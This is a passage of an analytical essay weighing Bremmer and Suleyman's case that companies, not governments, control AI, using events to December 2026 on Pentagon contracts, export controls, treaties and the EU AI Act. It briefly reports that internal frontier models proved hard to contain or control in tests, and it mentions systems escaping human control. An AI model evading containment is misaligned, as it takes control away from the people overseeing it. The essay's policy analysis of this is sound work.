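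Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. This exposes a weakness in Bremmer and Suleyman's argument, which treats "a handful" of companies as though they held power jointly. A government that can turn to a rival doesn't have to accept any one company's terms. Companies could impose a restriction on a determined buyer only if they all agreed on it or one of them had a clear lead.

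The government did not get everything it wanted either. It could punish Anthropic severely. According to the company's unrebutted evidence, the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Yet Anthropic kept its two restrictions. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation that Lin later struck down, one of Hegseth's senior officials was still negotiating with the company and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The administration had shown that it could exclude a supplier, but not that it could make one build or sell what it wanted. Using the Defense Production Act would have been a much better test of that power.

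### Who controls access and release

The US government also restricted who could have access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it lifted on June 30. Export controls restrict transfers to foreign countries or foreign nationals, so for 18 days Anthropic did not have sole control over access to the two models, although Bremmer and Suleyman had attributed that control to companies alone.

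Most governments have no such power. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal, a technology policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. These states also face the risk that Washington will do the same. For a country without its own frontier developer, it makes little practical difference whether a company or Washington cuts off access. *The AI Power Paradox* is more accurate about these countries than about the United States, since it says their access will depend on a few rich corporations and states.

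Companies have a stronger hold on models that they haven't released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely. A company can use such a model for its own research without selling it, and rules on sales or exports would not cover that use. Officials could at least learn what exists through early access to new models, which Executive Order 14409 addresses, but that access alone would not let them block a release.

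### Who can build, understand and direct it

The essay's argument is best supported when it comes to building AI. Segal puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the federal figure leaves out defence. Still, governments do not lead investment in AI as they did in nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet.

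A state can still direct AI that private companies build. Chinese companies also build the models, and their interests don't always match the state's, but Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. It sets long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. The exception that Bremmer and Suleyman make for China matters for their explanation, because if AI's speed and complexity were enough to put it beyond a government's control, Beijing would have lost control too. The difference between the two countries must come largely from their politics and law. A democracy may have good reasons not to copy China's methods, but that is a choice about how much power the state should have, not a limit set by the technology.

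The claim that companies "alone understand" their models needs more qualification. Segal agrees that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators, and warns that a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared. But outsiders can learn a great deal by testing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Groups such as METR and Epoch AI also measure the abilities of public models.

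The companies don't fully understand their models either. Claude can behave in ways its developers did not intend, and Anthropic told the Pentagon that it was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The government has conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. Still, the companies can examine a model earlier and more closely than anyone else, because they know how they trained it and can study it for months before others know it exists.

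That advantage matters more for some kinds of government action than for others. Officials can exclude a model because they don't trust it, and Rao and Katsas suggested at the hearing that unpredictability and distrust of the supplier might be reason enough. Writing a rule that allows a model's useful abilities and restrains its dangerous ones takes much more knowledge, most of which is still inside the companies.

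## Whether governments can catch up, and what the essay asks of them

Bremmer and Suleyman don't expect governments to gain that knowledge, or turn it into rules, by working as they do now. They write that most proposals for governing AI rely on "state-centric solutions of the twentieth century", in which political leaders bargain over rules. They reject legislation at its usual pace, a pause in development and a treaty like those on nuclear arms, each for a different reason.

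### Laws, pauses and treaties

Legislation struggles to keep pace with AI because models change within months, while the EU's earlier digital laws took a decade or more. In their article for the International Monetary Fund, Bremmer and Suleyman warned that today's rules might not be "effective or even relevant in a few months". They advised lawmakers to agree on principles first and avoid tying regulators to inflexible regimes. Britain's voluntary approach was looser, but they thought it was too weak to work.

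This argument is strongest against laws that describe the technology in detail. But legislatures often regulate technical industries by imposing a broad duty once and leaving an agency to revise the standards. A duty to show that a new model won't help anyone make a pathogen would still apply as models get larger, although the tests for it may become outdated. A government that already has the legal power can also act very fast. The export-control order of June 2026 froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, but according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the company then had to negotiate their release with no established rules or procedure.

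Bremmer and Suleyman base their case against a pause on the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Both see AI as zero-sum, and each would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". That is a reason not to stop alone, but it is a weak argument against a joint halt that each side could verify. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in AI that nobody can control. All governments should therefore be able, in principle, to agree to ban superintelligence.

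Browne has found a gap in the zero-sum view, which assumes that whoever builds the strongest AI will also control it. But to act on this, governments would have to agree on how close a model was to being uncontrollable, and every model short of that point still gives its owner an advantage. The rivalry has not eased since 2023. In GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), a clip from November, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Bremmer that the United States urgently needed stronger regulation, but that the race with China made it harder to slow down.

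When Bremmer and Suleyman discussed the essay at the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2023, Suleyman suggested going "a little slower" for the next five years or so and making developers show that their systems did no harm. He called this a "lightly held" instinct.

Bremmer and Suleyman think nuclear arms control is a poor model for AI treaties because AI is far easier to develop, steal and copy than a nuclear weapon, and because companies control it. They still want to apply the monitoring and verification methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres. These positions are partly compatible. Copying defeats controls on finished models, but data centres can't be copied and, like uranium enrichment plants, are large, expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors could count them. Inspectors would find it much harder to see what the chips were doing, since a data centre that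 trains a dangerous model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. In their IMF article, Bremmer and Suleyman predicted that verification would be harder for AI than it had been for nuclear weapons.

Private ownership is the weaker part of their objection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants because the member states agreed to make their companies comply. The few countries with very large data centres could make a similar deal on AI training, supported by hardware inspections. But these inspections would not reach models that people had already downloaded, so they could not meet the essay's demand for governance without gaps.

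### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman adapt the term "technoprudentialism" from macroprudential regulation, which protects the financial system as a whole, while ordinary bank supervision covers one bank at a time. They want institutions that would protect geopolitical stability in the same way.

Bremmer and Suleyman set out five principles for governing AI. Governance should be *precautionary*, preventing harm and requiring developers to prove that their systems meet some reasonable threshold of safety. It should be *agile* enough to change as AI does. It should be *inclusive*, giving scientists, trade unions and civil society groups a seat beside governments and companies, and having companies sign international agreements. It should be *impermeable*, covering every country and the whole supply chain, from chip factories to users, and it should be easy to join but hard to leave.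 Finally, it should be *targeted*, with different tools for different risks, such as disinformation and systems that might escape human control.

The essay's demands for agility and impermeability are hard to reconcile, because rules that bind every country need every country's consent, and changing them usually means asking for it again. Bremmer and Suleyman make their most practical proposal under targeting, where they say regulators need staff who can audit important models and direct access to those models.

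They also propose at least three new institutions. One, a global scientific panel, would establish the facts about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Bremmer told the Council on Foreign Relations that 193 countries now agree on how much the world has warmed because the UN created the climate panel. But agreement about warming has not produced agreement about how fast to cut emissions. The climate panel also takes five years or more to complete each full assessment, which would be far too slow for AI.

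The United States and China would need their own arrangement to prevent an arms race, with guardrails that a third party proposes and polices. Bremmer and Suleyman think the two governments are most likely to cooperate against the spread of systems that could threaten the authority of states, because neither wants those systems to spread.

A Geotechnology Stability Board would deal with crises. It would copy the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate their responses. On PBS, Bremmer and Suleyman compared the idea to the response to the 2008 financial crisis. But the Financial Stability Board has no legal power over its members and works by persuasion and peer pressure. Bremmer and Suleyman want the AI board to be able to take down an extremely dangerous model, or direct national authorities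 to do so. That would be a much greater power, but of doubtful use, because they say themselves that nobody can recall a model once it has spread. A fast order might help in the first hours after a release. After that, the board could do little more than warn people and help them defend themselves.

### Objections to the remedy

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told Bremmer and Suleyman that they had overlooked almost a decade of work on AI governance at the G7, the G20 and the OECD. In a letter to *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that ignoring this work made the problem look harder to solve than it was. Bremmer answered that he knew about the work, but that heads of government had not made it a priority until they came to believe that AI would affect matters they were already dealing with, such as relations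 with China and the war in Ukraine.

Rotenberg makes the stronger case on whether to start again. In 2019 the G20, which includes both the United States and China, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's, so the two rivals had already agreed on some aims. But the principles were not binding, and there is little sign that they slowed any developer down, so they don't show that governments can control AI.

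Helen Toner, then a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a different reason for using existing institutions. She said a single bill or agency for all of AI's problems was "never going to work". She wanted lawmakers to begin with the agencies that already regulate each sector, and give them the money, expertise and authority to deal with AI. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, would handle AI in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration would handle AI in medical devices. Lawmakers should look for problems that no agency covers only after doing this.

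Six weeks after publishing the essay, Suleyman said that existing regimes could achieve a lot, and that the gaps concerned AI that acts autonomously or improves its own code. He also called himself "a big fan" of the EU's approach. Yet the essay calls regulation to date inadequate, including the EU's, and proposes "starting from scratch". The two views are consistent only if the new institutions are for problems that no national agency can handle, such as an arms race or a dangerous model from abroad. That is a more modest and more convincing proposal than rebuilding regulation "from the ground up".

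Regulatory capture is a harder objection to answer, because Suleyman was running an AI company when he asked for companies to join the rule-making. He and Bremmer reply that some decisions belong to governments alone and that states should always keep "final veto power". But a veto doesn't help officials recognise a bad rule, and companies that supply the facts and the first draft can shape a rule long before anyone votes on it. Bremmer described the American approach similarly at the Council, saying that officials ask companies what the government has failed to understand and what it should do, and then ask for more. Direct access to models would protect governments better than a veto, because officials who can run their own tests depend less on what developers tell them.

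Bremmer also said he was "not super comfortable" with companies and governments governing together. He accepted it because he thought there was no time for anything better. But institutions that governments build in a hurry can last for decades, and the companies would keep their role in them.

By July 2026 the companies were asking for regulation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted an American-led global watchdog, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency like the FAA with the power to block unsafe models. Executives who only wanted lenient rules probably wouldn't ask for either. But they may still be acting out of self-interest, because strict licensing could hurt smaller rivals and open-weight developers more than Google or Anthropic.

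If Bremmer and Suleyman are right about incentives, it is also hard to see who would build any of this. They concede that few powerful groups want to contain AI and that "all incentives point toward continued inaction". They answer that a well-designed regime would suit everyone, because uncontained AI would be bad for business and for every country. But each country may still do best by breaking the rules while the others obey them. The British think tank Chatham House thinks countries are unlikely to cooperate proactively and suggests that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis. The essay's own model, the Financial Stability Board, supports this view, because governments set it up in 2009, after the financial crash. An AI board set up after a crisis would come too late for the precaution that Bremmer and Suleyman put first.

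Governments could start with a narrower agreement. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Amodei has suggested democracies begin with agreements that serve authoritarian states equally well, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would require less trust than a general limit on AI, because neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists create a pathogen.

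### The record to December 2026

The EU's AI Act has moved faster than the laws Bremmer and Suleyman compared it with, but more slowly than they forecast. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply from August 2026, and the rules for AI in certain regulated products from August 2027, so even the original timetable extended beyond the essay's date of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2028.

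The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the best evidence that an ordinary legislature can adapt. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate chapter on these models. Lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared, and it took effect before most of the original text. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Companies helped draft the code of practice that explains how to comply, much as Bremmer and Suleyman had recommended, though Meta then refused to sign it. The whole process took a little over four years, and several generations of models came out in that time.

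Of the three proposed institutions, the scientific panel has come closest to what Bremmer and Suleyman described. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and report every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss the findings, with a first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel cannot prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Bremmer and Suleyman had said each institution would need the support of all the major AI powers.

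Bremmer predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States and China would begin AI talks around that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit, and that companies would join them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to talks at the summit, and officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents also agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a small step, but someone who saw the rivalry as strictly zero-sum would not have expected it.

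The United States and China have since moved further apart. Reuters reported that Chinese officials used talks in July 2026 to defend distillation as a standard technique. The same month, Brookings prepared a briefing for a policy dialogue, titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Hendrix's *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi planned to meet in late September. On September 28, Bremmer wrote in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the two countries appeared to be heading for confrontation instead of cooperation.

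Nothing like the Geotechnology Stability Board exists. The nearest thing is a network that government AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 to share testing methods. China was not a founding member, and the network cannot order anyone to withdraw a model.

Washington's main new instrument is again a set of promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*, from November 2026.) In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to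 hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The deadlines make it easier to see who has complied, but the commitments are voluntary, so Bremmer and Suleyman's objection to the July 2023 pledges applies equally to these.

### What Bremmer and Suleyman said in 2026

Bremmer has become gloomier about cooperation. In GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*, a clip from the 2026 Munich Security Conference, he said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. In GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (August 31, 2026), he argued that almost nobody was governing the technology.

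Bremmer still wants an international remedy. GZERO Media reports that in another video he said oversight "can't just be the tech companies" or the American government. He thinks rules in one country will not work because start-ups already widely use Chinese models, which are cheap and increasingly competitive. He compared AI with nuclear weapons and financial crises, which also forced countries to work together. In 2023 he and Suleyman called the nuclear comparison increasingly out of date, but they were rejecting it as a model for a treaty. He now uses it to argue that no country can manage alone.

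Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, has focused on what companies should do. In September he published a code of conduct for Microsoft's models that puts human control first, and told Herrera that the leading laboratories should now coordinate by disclosing their models' abilities to "responsible third parties". He said the obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside companies included finding a neutral party and deciding what the job would involve. Anthropic has since begun to do so, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff members had received access much like its employees'. A joint slowdown would be harder to arrange, because AI executives have said they would need the government's consent to avoid breaking antitrust law, and Trump has dismissed the most serious fears about AI as exaggerated.

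In September, Suleyman said people should not automatically regard regulation as bad (Gao, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, 2026). He also warned that AI could become a "new silicon species" if developers gave it its own objectives and resources (Eastern Eye, *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman*, 2026).

His firmest statement came on November 30. Asked how companies should keep AI aligned with human well-being, he said "if we can't align it we should not build it", and that in that case they should "stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). In 2023 he and Bremmer had explained why governments would never accept a pause while a rival kept going. A company that stopped on its own would have the same reason to fear its competitors.
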